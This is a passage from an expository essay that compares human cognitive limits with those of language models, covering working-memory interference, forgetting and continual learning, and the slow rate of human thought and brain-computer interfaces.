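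The theorem has two conditions that matter for machines. It applies only to systems that measure similarity with limited precision. With perfect precision, a sharply peaked code can do both tasks perfectly. The theorem also leaves out compositional codes, so it covers confusing red with orange but not working out which colour belongs to which shape.

A machine could also avoid the choice between codes by keeping two records, a coarse one for generalising and an exact one for recognition. A language model has something like this, because its context window keeps the exact text while its internal representations capture the meaning. If limited storage were the only problem, such a model should easily handle tasks that exceed human working memory.

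### Images with several objects

Researchers first tested the idea on vision-language models, language models that also accept images. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) gave tests from human psychology to leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In one test, the models had to find a green circle among red circles. They were always right, even with 50 red circles, because nothing else was green. In another, they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, where each distractor shares one feature with the target. Accuracy was about 90 per cent with five objects and dropped substantially as the number grew. People who have to answer quickly show the same pattern.

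The models also counted objects well up to about five, but their accuracy fell sharply from six onwards. People can judge the number of objects at a glance, without counting, up to about four to six.

The models' accuracy depended on the objects' features as well as their number. They counted objects of different colours and shapes better than identical ones. When describing a scene, they made more errors if objects shared features in ways that invited mix-ups. For example, a model shown a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle might report a yellow X. A theory based on interference predicts this pattern, which a simple limit on the number of storage slots would not explain.

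In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside Qwen2.5-VL by comparing the model's internal representations of letters in different colours. Letters that shared a colour or a shape had partly similar codes, as a compositional code predicts. If the model used a separate code for every combination, a red L would be no more similar to a red T than to a blue H. The correlation with the compositional prediction was 0.93, compared with 0.63 for separate codes. When the model searched for a target, its attention went mainly to the distractors that shared a feature with the target.

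They then trained some copies of the model to answer immediately and others to "point" first, by writing down the coordinates, shape and colour of one object at a time.

Both kinds learned to find a single target among 50 objects almost perfectly, but only the pointing version still succeeded when the picture contained several targets. More targets should make the search easier, so the immediate version had probably learned a statistical shortcut. In the counting task, the models trained on pictures with up to 10 objects and were tested on pictures with 11 to 15. The pointing version did well, but the immediate version's accuracy dropped to zero for the larger numbers.

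Like a person searching a crowded picture, the pointing models handle one object at a time, so the features of different objects do not mix. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that in Molmo, a separate model that could already point, internal attention moved from object to object along with the written coordinates. When they swapped the attention patterns for two objects, the coordinates changed accordingly, so the attention was guiding the answer.

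Pointing works around the limit without removing it. The model still uses a compositional code and mixes up features when it must take in the whole scene in one step. It also needs more time for each extra object. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained their models on worked examples generated by a program for each task, a method they consider impractical for visual reasoning in general. Both versions still had difficulty counting things in real photographs, even for numbers that had appeared in training.

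### Interference in text that the model can still consult

Written text is a harder test of the theory, because a language model can look back at every earlier word. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, used the N-back task described in the first section, with letters as the items. Suppose N is 2 and the letters are R, T, K, R. The model should compare the last R with the T two steps earlier, so the correct answer is "no match". The first R is a lure, because it matches the last R but comes three steps before it instead of two.

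Gong tested 15 language models from three families, with 70 million to 14 billion weights. Each prompt contained an instruction, three solved examples and a new sequence of 24 letters. Gong scored each model by its sensitivity, or $d'$, which is the distance between its responses to matches and non-matches in units of their spread, where zero means guessing.

Median sensitivity fell from 2.57 when N was 1 to 0.91 when N was 4 and 0.52 when N was 6. For someone with no bias towards either answer and equal numbers of matches and non-matches, the fall from 2.57 to 0.52 would be a drop from about 90 per cent correct to about 60. The largest model started at 4.28 and still fell to 1.15. Lures caused most of the errors, as they do in people. When N was 2, the models typically accepted 79 per cent of the lures next to the correct position as matches, but only 4 per cent of other non-matching letters.

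All the letters were still in the context window, so forgetting could not explain the model's errors. Gong compared two other explanations. In the first, attention is too imprecise to single out the right position, so the model reads a neighbouring letter instead. In the second, attention finds the right letter, but traces of other letters interfere with the decision.

The evidence favours interference. Gong identified the attention heads (parallel copies of the attention process) that mattered most for the task and checked where they were directed when a model missed a true match. They were directed away from the correct item in only 16 per cent of misses when N was 2, 7 per cent when N was 3 and 8 per cent when N was 4.

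False alarms looked different at first, because attention usually did go to the lure. These heads attend to where the same letter appeared earlier, which on these trials is the lure's position. The models still had the information needed to reject the lure. A simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity could tell matches from lures almost perfectly, even though the model's own answers barely distinguished them.

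Gong then changed the models directly and measured the effect on sensitivity:

| Change to the model | Median change in $d'$ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the attention of the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| Halve the information about which letter each earlier item was, except the correct one | +0.60 |
| Remove a random part of the representation of the same size | −0.03 |
| Remove the identity of the correct letter | −1.54 |

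Suppressing the competing letters helped in 42 of 43 cases. In the largest model, it raised sensitivity at N = 3 from 1.60 to 3.38, higher than the model's unaided sensitivity at N = 2. This is good evidence that interference causes the errors, but suppression is not a practical fix because the researcher has to know the correct letter in advance.

*Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong et al., 2026) reached a similar conclusion through different experiments. It found that models store several items in overlapping representations, and that suppressing some of this content improves performance. Models that did better on its tests also tended to score higher on general benchmarks, although larger and better-trained models may do better on both.

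However, a low score on the N-back task does not necessarily mean that memory failed. Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?*, used positions on a grid instead of letters. When instructed to compare each position with the one two or three steps back, the models drifted to an easier task, and their responses better fitted a comparison with the previous position. Gong checked for this drift and found it in only 14 of 90 cases, all in small models with N at 4 or more.

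The problem also appears in tests that don't use letters. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), a model reads a list that repeatedly gives the same entries new values, and it must report the latest value of each. A nurse does something similar when looking for each patient's latest temperature in a chart with twenty successive readings per patient. Accuracy fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of updates, in models from 0.6 billion to over 600 billion weights. According to Kutomanov's review of this work, one model was almost always right when it tracked two entries but right less than 5 per cent of the time when it tracked 46, although the text was equally long. Larger models did better, but a longer context window made no significant difference.

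The resemblance to human memory has limits. In *Transformers Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models conflicting information and found that earlier items tended to displace later ones, the reverse of the usual human pattern. But Xiong and colleagues found a bias towards recent items. Interference occurs in both people and language models, but its direction seems to depend on the task.

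### How stronger models perform

The 15 models that Gong tested are small, and the newest family dates from 2024. More recent models do far better on standard tests of human memory. The models in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) were nearly perfect on all ten tasks they received, including repeating lists of digits. Asking them to imitate a person with a limited memory made little difference. They scored like a person only when the researchers forced them to work through a small separate memory store.

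*Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators* (2026) similarly reports that large models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro are more accurate than people and almost never accept a false statement about what they have read. Removing some of the information at random lowered the models' overall accuracy to the human level, but the models did not fail on the same items as people.

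These tests mostly measure whether a model can find something in its context window. Keeping track of a changing situation is harder, but models have improved rapidly at this too. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes a spatial working-memory task in which the model searches boxes for hidden tokens. Gemini 3 Pro scored a perfect 1.00 on one version and 0.96 on a longer one that took it about three times as many guesses. The previous generation, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.73 and 0.48.

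*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) measured how many objects models could count. Across three successive releases of Claude Opus, this number fell from 622 to 133, while scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, rose. The better puzzle scores evidently did not come from a larger capacity for counting. Even 133 objects is far more than a person can take in at a glance, although the comparison is loose because people can also count to 133 if they have time.

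Following many instructions at once is a more practical test. Kutomanov describes a 2025 benchmark called IFScale, in which a model has to write a business report that includes up to 500 specified words. The best of 20 models included 68 per cent of the 500. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which write out intermediate steps before answering, were almost flawless up to a certain number of words, after which their accuracy fell quickly.

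*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules to follow at the same time. Kutomanov reports that by 80 rules, almost none of any model's answers obeyed all of them. This can happen even when a model follows each individual rule most of the time. If it follows each rule 95 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will follow all 80 less than 2 per cent of the time. Even at 99 per cent for each rule, it would follow all 80 in fewer than half of its answers.

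Kutomanov's own experiment avoids this difficulty by counting each rule separately. GPT-4o mini, a small model, had to follow rules for replacing one word with another in a meaningless text. It could follow about 37 or 38 rules and still make 95 per cent of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, the number fell to 18 or 19. A person who could see the list would probably make few mistakes, but would have to keep looking back at it.

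Long inputs cause similar problems. In the NoLiMa test, also described by Kutomanov, a model has to find a fact that shares no words with the question. GPT-4o was right 99.3 per cent of the time with short texts and 69.7 per cent with texts of 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its maximum input length. In another test, users gave their requirements at different points in a long conversation. Repeating them all at the end raised the share that the models satisfied by 22 percentage points, so part of the difficulty was finding the requirements again.

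### Whether training or scale could remove the remaining limit

One reply is that interference is just a weakness of today's models, which better training will remove. Gong provides some of the best evidence for this. Very small two-layer transformers, trained only on the N-back task, showed no decline as N rose from 1 to 6. Among the models trained for a single N, those with the best-performing position encoding kept a sensitivity between 6.4 and 7.2. One network trained on all six versions did even better. The first layer can copy the letter from N steps back into the current position, and the second can then compare the two letters. The limit that Gong and a colleague had earlier found in small transformers applied only to single-layer networks.

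This proves that the transformer design does not make interference inevitable, but it is weaker evidence about general-purpose models. A network that only compares letters can arrange its codes in whatever way suits that task. Frankland and colleagues would expect it to do well, just as they expect people to overcome the limit on practised combinations. A general-purpose model, however, uses the same representation of a letter for spelling, algebra and everything else. The harder test is whether a model can avoid interference on unpractised combinations while still generalising well.

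Gong's larger models performed better than the smaller ones, but they also gained more from having the competing letters suppressed. Interference therefore still limited even the largest model, which was 200 times the size of the smallest. The strongest models of late 2026 are more powerful and better trained, and the jump from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro shows how much can change in one generation. A trend that ends at 14 billion weights is a poor basis for predicting their performance.

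The stronger models may succeed by working around the limit. A reasoning model can write out the letters with their positions, or check its instructions one at a time, before it answers. Like pointing at objects, this bypasses the limit but takes extra time. A fair test of whether the limit has been removed would make the model answer immediately, without any intermediate writing. If it still did well on unfamiliar material, that would be evidence against the claim that the trade-off matters in practice at this scale.

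Engineers have removed one limit on working memory and raised another. A context window keeps every item exactly, so a language model does not lose the fifth square or the eighth digit as a person does. But it still has difficulty using the right item when many similar ones compete with it. In many current tests, this difficulty begins to matter at dozens or hundreds of items, and it depends on how similar the items are as well as how many there are. If Frankland and colleagues are right, it results from using codes that generalise, and a designer can reduce it with longer codes, special training or step-by-step work. Their theory gives no reason to think that the human figure of four is the best compromise for a machine, which has different resources.

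## Forgetting and lasting memory

Working memory holds a few items for seconds, while long-term memory can hold a friend's face for life. But people also lose long-term memories. Most can't say what they had for lunch three Tuesdays ago, or solve equations they could solve at school. A computer can easily store a record indefinitely, so forgetting seems an obvious limit to leave out of a designed mind. But leaving it out might not help if forgetting is useful.

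### Memory that follows need

In 1991 the psychologists John Anderson and Lael Schooler proposed that human forgetting fits the world people live in. They studied how words recur in New York Times headlines and in speech to young children, and how senders recur in a person's email. A word from yesterday's headlines has a good chance of appearing again today, and a word last seen three months ago has a much smaller one. The odds of meeting an item again fell roughly as a power of the time $t$ since its last appearance:

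$$\text{odds of need} = A\,t^{-b}.$$

Here $A$ and $b$ are constants. If $b$ were one half, waiting four times as long would halve the odds. Human forgetting curves have a similar shape, falling steeply at first and slowly later. On this account, memory keeps an item available roughly in proportion to the chance that the person will need it, as a librarian keeps the most requested books near the desk.

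The argument depends on memory taking effort to search. If every old memory came to mind as readily as yesterday's, a person would have to sort through thousands of useless ones to find the one that mattered. This justifies ranking memories, but not erasing them. A machine with ample storage and fast search could keep everything and first retrieve the items most likely to be needed. Even if forgetting suits people's needs on average, not every loss is useful. For example, someone gains nothing by forgetting where they put a passport two years ago.

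### "Less is more" in language learning

A bolder proposal is that a poor memory helps people learn. Children usually end up speaking a new language better than adults who start at the same time, even though their memories are worse. In 1990 Elissa Newport suggested that their weaker memories are the reason. A child who remembers only small pieces of what she hears may find it easier to notice the parts that make up words and sentences.

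Jeffrey Elman reported support for this in 1993. He trained small neural networks on an artificial language and found that they learned its grammar better if their memory started short and grew during training. But when Douglas Rohde and David Plaut ran similar simulations in 1999, their networks learned as well or better with the full language and an unrestricted memory from the start.

Transformers learn language very well with a perfect record of every word in the context window, which seemed to refute Elman, but they also train on far more text than any child hears. In *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, Thamma and Heilbron (2025) therefore trained small transformers on datasets of 10 million and 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of two to five and by the age of twelve. In some of the models, the memory of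 earlier words faded.

They did this by multiplying each attention weight by a retention value between 0 and 1. For a token $d$ places back, the value is

$$B(d) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d < E \\[4pt] 1 - \left(\dfrac{d-E+1}{n-E}\right)^{1/(e\alpha)} & \text{if } E \le d < n. \end{cases}$$

Here $n$ is the length of the context window, $E$ is the number of most recent tokens kept intact in a buffer, $\alpha$ sets how steep the decay is, and $e$ is about 2.718. With a 256-token window, a 10-token buffer and an $\alpha$ of 2, the first token outside the buffer keeps 64 per cent of its weight, and a token 100 places back keeps 17 per cent.

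Without a buffer, fading memory made the models slightly worse at predicting text. Their output contained many spelling errors, probably because the decay disrupted connections even within a single word. Thamma and Heilbron then added a buffer of 5 to 10 tokens, or about three to seven words, on the grounds that people keep a near-perfect trace of the last moment of sound. With the larger buffer, the models gave the correct next token about 1.4 per cent more probability than models with perfect memory when trained on 10 million words, and about 2.1 per cent more when trained on 100 million.

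The models were also tested on picking the grammatical sentence from a pair. Fading memory raised their accuracy by 1.0 percentage point with the smaller collection and 2.3 points with the larger. The gains came mostly from rules that link nearby words, such as subject-verb agreement, and accuracy did not fall significantly on any type of grammar.

These effects are small. The improvement in prediction was about as large as the difference between two training runs that differ only in their random starting point. The improvement is still convincing because each model with fading memory was paired with one without it that had the same starting point and order of training text, and the advantage appeared consistently across pairs.

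The same models were worse at predicting how long people spend reading each word. This held for both sizes of training text and both sets of reading data, one from 181 people who pressed a button to see each word and one that tracked the eyes of ten people. Fading memory therefore made the models better at language but less like human readers, so the experiment is weak evidence that forgetting helps children in the same way.

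Thamma and Heilbron expect the benefit to shrink when models train on billions or trillions of words, because a model with that much data can learn from the data that nearby words matter most. But the benefit did not shrink between 10 and 100 million words, and nobody knows how much data it would take for it to disappear. Results might also differ for novels or computer code, where distant passages depend on each other. At most, the experiment supports a modest form of "less is more", in which a suitable memory limit substitutes for some data, so it gives a designer with plenty of data no reason to build in forgetting.

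### People who forget less

A few people remember almost every day of their adult lives. Given a date from decades ago, they can say what day of the week it was and what they did, and records such as diaries usually confirm their answers. Psychologists call this highly superior autobiographical memory, and it is the closest thing to a natural experiment in removing forgetting from a human mind.

Highly superior autobiographical memory is a surprisingly narrow ability. In 2012 Aurora LePort and colleagues tested eleven people who have it and found that they scored about the same as others of their age and sex on most standard laboratory memory tests. A later study by the same group also tested attention, verbal fluency, planning and visual working memory, and found only modest advantages on a few tests. In 2013 Lawrence Patihis and colleagues reported that twenty people with this ability were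 as susceptible to false memories as other people, for example of a word that fitted a list but had not been on it.

These people seem to lose memories more slowly rather than form better ones. In another comparison, they recalled the past week about as well as other people did, and their advantage appeared only for events at least a month old. Brains can therefore differ enough for some people to keep personal memories for decades, with little effect on their other abilities. The evidence comes from a few dozen self-selected people, many of whom habitually go over their past. It also concerns personal events, and a lasting memory for everything one studies might be more useful.

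Engineers have tried to improve memory with electrical stimulation. Robert Hampson and colleagues reported the best-known attempt in 2018. Their participants were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed to form new memories. Each patient looked at a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. The researchers recorded the firing of neurons in one part of the hippocampus and built a model that predicted the firing in a second part, further along the pathway, when the patient remembered correctly. They then stimulated the second part with the predicted pattern while the patient looked at new pictures. Performance improved by 37 per cent on the task and by 35 per cent on a later recognition test.

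Other trials have had mixed results. In 2016 Joshua Jacobs and colleagues found that stimulating the hippocampus and a neighbouring region with a pattern not tailored to the patient worsened memory in 49 patients. In 2018 Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues reported that 25 patients recalled about 15 per cent more words when a computer stimulated the side of the brain only when it predicted that learning would fail. In 2024 Hampson's group tried to strengthen memory for particular kinds of picture in 14 patients. Memory changed noticeably in about a fifth of cases, sometimes for the worse.

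All of these patients had epilepsy, which often damages memory, so the devices may partly restore a lost ability rather than raise a normal one. The tests measured memory for pictures or word lists over minutes or hours. They show that a machine can influence how memories form, which makes removing this limit possible in principle. No trial has shown that a healthy person can be made to forget less in general, or that such a person would reason better.

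### Written and digital stores

People have worked around forgetting for thousands of years by writing things down. A library holds far more than any brain and does not fade in the same way, but it helps only people who know what to look up. People also can't notice a connection between two facts when they have neither in mind.

Relying on an external store can also weaken unaided recall. In an experiment that Betsy Sparrow and colleagues published in 2011, participants typed trivia statements into a computer. Half believed the computer would save the statements, and half believed it would erase them. The first group later remembered fewer statements. A large project in 2018 failed to replicate a different experiment from the same paper, so the wider claim that the internet changes how people remember deserves caution.

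The loss may improve memory for other things. Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone found in 2015 that people who saved one file before studying another remembered the second file better, presumably because the first no longer interfered with it.

### What a language model keeps and loses

Language models have nearly the opposite profile. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, people could repeat 6.88 digits on average, and every model could repeat 20. The strongest models can now also find the right item in very long texts. One test places eight similar requests in a long conversation and asks for the reply to a particular one. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the new model scored 96.3 per cent on conversations of half a million to a million tokens, compared with 73.8 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At least this kind of interference within the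 context window has thus become much weaker in one generation.

Developers normally stop changing a model's weights before releasing it. When a conversation ends, the model itself retains nothing from it, so a user who corrects a mistake on Monday may have to correct it again on Tuesday. For this reason, the 2025 paper "A Definition of AGI" scored leading models near zero on long-term memory storage.

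The ability to keep learning from experience without losing earlier knowledge is called continual learning. The benchmark *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes every method for it with one formula:

$$(\theta_{n+1},\, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n,\, s_n,\, e_n).$$

The model's weights are $\theta$, and $s$ is whatever the system stores outside them, such as notes. After each new experience $e$, an update rule $U$ changes one or both. Changing $s$ alone bypasses the model's inability to learn, because the model itself is unchanged if the store is taken away. If changing $\theta$ works, it removes the inability.

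### Retrieval and notes

In retrieval, a program cuts past conversations or documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts each new request the same way, finds the stored passages with the most similar numbers and pastes them into the context window. The model then reads them like any other text, but it cannot use passages that the search missed.

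After each task, a model can also write notes on what it learned, and the program puts them at the start of the next task. Notes also help when one long task fills the context window. Models used to write a summary and continue from it, but each summary could lose a detail such as why an attempted repair had failed. In OpenAI's programming tool Codex, GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes from one window to the next and search the earlier windows for anything the notes left out.

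More memory does not always help. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on sequences of related problems in six fields. In one sequence, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels, and it scores higher if it makes fewer searches. A system that works out the labels early can answer later questions quickly. Halfway through, the database changes, which makes some of what the system learned wrong.

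To separate learning from ability, the researchers ran every system twice, once with its past experience and once with a fresh start on each problem. If $r_{\text{exp}}$ and $r_{\text{fresh}}$ are its average scores in the two conditions and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible score, its gain is

$$\frac{r_{\text{exp}} - r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{fresh}}}.$$

A system that scores 0.40 with a fresh start and 0.55 with experience, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 25 per cent. The best result was about this high:

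| Way of remembering | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the whole history in the context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Retrieve the ten most relevant memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| Keep a notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.5 |
| Maintain a playbook of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.8 |

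Keeping the whole history in context beat most of the purpose-built memory systems. With GPT-5.4, this method and retrieval were about equal, at 20.1 and 20.2 per cent. A common failure was reaching a wrong conclusion early and keeping it despite feedback. The memory systems also stored false generalisations and outdated facts. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a related experiment in which a model repeatedly rewrote and condensed its own notes. The notes improved its work at first, but eventually it did worse than with no notes.

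These systems can store almost anything, so the hard part becomes deciding what is still true and what matters now. Anderson and Schooler thought human forgetting serves this purpose. A machine doesn't have to delete old notes, but it needs some way to stop relying on them.

### How new learning overwrites old skills

Training changes weights that many tasks share, and this can destroy what the model learned before. For example, suppose a network with two inputs and two weights, whose output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, has learned to output 1 when both inputs are 1, using weights of 0.5 and 0.5. It is then trained only on a new case, in which inputs of 1 and 0 should give 0. Only the first weight affects this output, so training reduces it to 0. The network now gets the new case right, but its output for the old one has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

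The model could have fit both cases, since weights of 0 and 1 satisfy them exactly. Training did not find those weights because the new data did not include the old case. Researchers noticed this effect in 1989 and call it catastrophic forgetting. In today's large models, the forgetting is more often gradual. *Thomson* (2026) describes a slow loss of particular skills that is hard to detect, though *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that the losses grow with the size of the model.

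*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) tested a model on older general-knowledge questions after teaching it new facts. The model's score fell by 89 per cent when training could change all of its weights, and by 71 per cent when training changed only a small added set of weights, a common way to save computation. The best method used a model with many separate memory slots and changed only the slots that the new facts activated unusually strongly. That model learned as many new facts, but its score on the older questions fell by only 11 per cent. Less sharing thus reduced interference, as it does when people practise two tasks together.

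Another remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. In the tiny network, this would produce weights of 0 and 1. Replay almost eliminated forgetting in *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026), which trained models in stages to manage computing platforms. But the developer has to store the old examples, which privacy rules or a lack of space may prevent. A third method, elastic weight consolidation, slows changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks.

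*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to teach a model new skills without retraining it on old examples. The model first answers a question unaided. The same model, given a worked demonstration in its context window, then serves as the teacher, and training moves the unaided model's predictions towards the teacher's. Because the model is trained on its own answers rather than on text from elsewhere, its existing behaviour changes less. A single model learned several skills in sequence this way without getting worse at the earlier ones.

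Some forgetting may not be necessary for learning. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, froze different parts of language models during further training to find where forgetting occurred. It was concentrated in the numbers the network uses to score possible output tokens, specifically those for tokens that hardly appear in the new text. If a model trains further on Korean, for instance, these would include many English tokens. The new learning took place elsewhere in the network. In seven stable set-ups with models of up to 12 billion weights, a one-line change to the training procedure removed between 39 and 68 per cent of the forgetting without reducing what the models learned.

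### Continual learning in late 2026

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on the same 8-billion-weight model. The model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, and then about biology. One method that only rewrote the model's instructions raised its finance score by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. Only a version of self-distillation ended at or above the starting level on all three tasks.

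The same methods did less well when facts changed. The researchers took facts that differed between monthly copies of Wikipedia and tested whether the model could replace the old answer while leaving other knowledge alone. Self-distillation, which preserves existing knowledge, struggled to correct outdated knowledge. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens the model's high-scoring attempts, adapted best but was sensitive to errors in the scoring. Evidently a method can protect old knowledge too well, and continual learning requires some forgetting of what is outdated.

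The best measurements of memory in the strongest models involve notes and other external stores. *Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, contains 120 professional tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another. In one task, an engineer checks an old processor design for bugs, repairs it and writes a notice to customers. Given feedback and a second attempt after each failure, the best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the assignments and completed 23.3 per cent of the tasks.

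These figures understate how well the system did on the work it reached. An assignment passes only if it meets every requirement, of which there are about 27 on average, and a system that fails one assignment fails the rest of that task. If the chance of success were the same for each assignment, completing 23.3 per cent of the tasks would mean passing about three quarters of the assignments attempted. The main test also has no comparison version in which the system starts fresh, so its results cannot distinguish poor learning from difficult work. Asawa and colleagues can distinguish the two, but the newest model they tested dates from April 2026, and more capable models have been released since.

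Predictions about this problem have varied widely. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who expected continual learning to be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in an interview summarised by Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The published results fall short of a general solution, but several methods remove most overwriting in models of moderate size, so the results do not support the view that overwriting is inevitable.

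It is less clear whether the strongest models need to change their weights. *When Memories Get Good* argues that better notes and longer context windows may be enough, since each generation of models uses them more skilfully. A new employee often needs six months to become useful, and a large enough window could hold a record of those six months. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* rejects this idea because a record that grows with every user and every day becomes unmanageable, and because storing experience in weights forces a system to compress it, which helps the system generalise. The essay compares a model's context to the memory of rare people who can recite tables of random numbers years later, which is not the same as understanding them.

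Updating the weights also has a practical drawback. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, the engineer Gabe Goodhart points out that companies trust a model partly because it works the same way today as it did yesterday. A model that learned from each user could behave differently for each one, and its developer would have to test it repeatedly. Notes are easier to inspect, correct and delete, so a developer may prefer to use them to bypass the limit even after it becomes possible to remove it.

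## Speed of thought and speed of communication

Human thought is slow compared with electronics, but "slow" can refer to three rates: how fast neurons signal, how fast a person makes the choices that matter for a task, and how fast the person can communicate those choices. An engineer could raise one without raising the others. For example, being able to type faster would not help a writer who doesn't know what to say next.

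Neurons fire slowly and send their signals at no more than 120 metres a second, while processors can exchange signals at the speed of light. In the passage AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom concludes that anything the brain does in under a second can take little more than a hundred sequential steps. Brains compensate by running billions of neurons in parallel, which gives them an enormous total signalling capacity, though people's behaviour reflects very little of it.

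### The estimate of 10 bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so 10 bits can pick out one possibility among $2^{10}$, or about a thousand. Markus Meister told The Transmitter that a typist could produce about a thousand different strings of letters in the next second.

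The calculation for typing starts from an advanced typist's speed of 120 words a minute:

$$2\ \frac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\ \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \frac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}.$$

A character of English text carries only about 1 bit of information on average, because readers can often guess the next letter. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits. Typists rely on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters.

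Zheng and Meister collected similar figures for other activities:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Choosing a response to a signal | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects, over half a second | 30–50 |

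Perception and movement can be timed separately when someone solves a Rubik's cube. The cube has about $2^{65}$ possible arrangements. A record holder took about 5.5 seconds to take in the arrangement he was given, then about seven seconds to solve it. If slow hands were the main limit, solving should have taken far longer than looking.

The senses transmit information much faster than people act on it. By Zheng and Meister's figures, the colour receptors of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, over 100 million times the rate of behaviour. Other estimates of the gap are smaller. *The restless brain* estimates that each optic nerve carries about a million bits per second, a hundredth of Zheng and Meister's upper figure for that nerve. It puts conscious awareness at 100 bits per second or less, so the optic nerve's rate is still at least ten thousand times higher.

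Slow neurons do not explain the gap, because a single neuron in the cortex, firing a few times a second, transmits about 10 bits per second. Choosing also seems to require little tissue. One simulated circuit that reproduces simple perceptual decisions has only 2,000 neurons, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. Zheng and Meister attribute much of the gap to the senses processing many signals in parallel while thought follows one line at a time. They suggest that this limit began with early animals, whose brains had a single body to steer towards food, but they know of no convincing account of what enforces it now. One candidate is the theory that tasks interfere because they share representations. However, its tests involve only a handful of tasks, so they fall far short of explaining a 100-million-fold gap.

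### Objections to the measure

One objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei found the case for conscious tasks "airtight", but expected much higher rates if the count included unconscious processes such as walking (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025).

Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, calculates in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that describing the posture of 14 joint groups, each with ten possible positions, ten times a second takes about 465 bits per second. He also imagines a fairground game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop on seeing a picture of a cat and the right hoop on seeing a picture of a dog. Each picture calls for a one-bit decision, but the throw requires continuous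 control of the whole body.

Both sides can be right, because they count different things. Zheng and Meister include only differences that change the outcome of the task, so they treat a slightly harder keystroke as noise. Their figure measures how fast people choose between outcomes, while Angle's measures how much detail it takes to carry out a choice.

A second weakness is that the result depends on how much predictability the calculation assumes. The same collection of figures includes 39 bits per second for speech in 17 languages but only 13 for listening to English, mainly because the method used for the higher figure takes less account of context. The estimate is therefore accurate to within a factor of a few, which is enough to establish a gap this large.

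The evidence that people with photographic memories can memorise information much faster than 10 bits per second is weak. One report describes a person who seemed to memorise patterns of dots at about 100 bits per second, but Zheng and Meister know of no later study that supports it. World champions in memory contests stay close to 10 bits per second.

The measure also doesn't reflect how good a choice is. Suppose a chess player thinks for ten minutes and then picks one of 32 plausible moves. That is 5 bits in 600 seconds, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second, whether the player is a beginner or a grandmaster. Raising this rate would let a person make more choices in the same time, but not necessarily better ones.

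### From electrodes to confirmed choices

A brain–computer interface records brain activity and turns it into text, cursor movements or commands. Elon Musk founded the company Neuralink partly to let people exchange information with AI faster than their bodies allow. Zheng and Meister quote him as saying, "You just can't communicate through your fingers." They predict that his brain would communicate at about 10 bits per second through an implant too, and that a telephone would therefore serve him just as well.

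Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* why a better connection need not bring a proportional gain. Engineers often use "bandwidth" to mean the device's capacity, which is how many channels it has and how finely it records. Only part of what it records lets a computer distinguish one brain state from another, and only some of those states correspond to something the person has chosen to express and would confirm.

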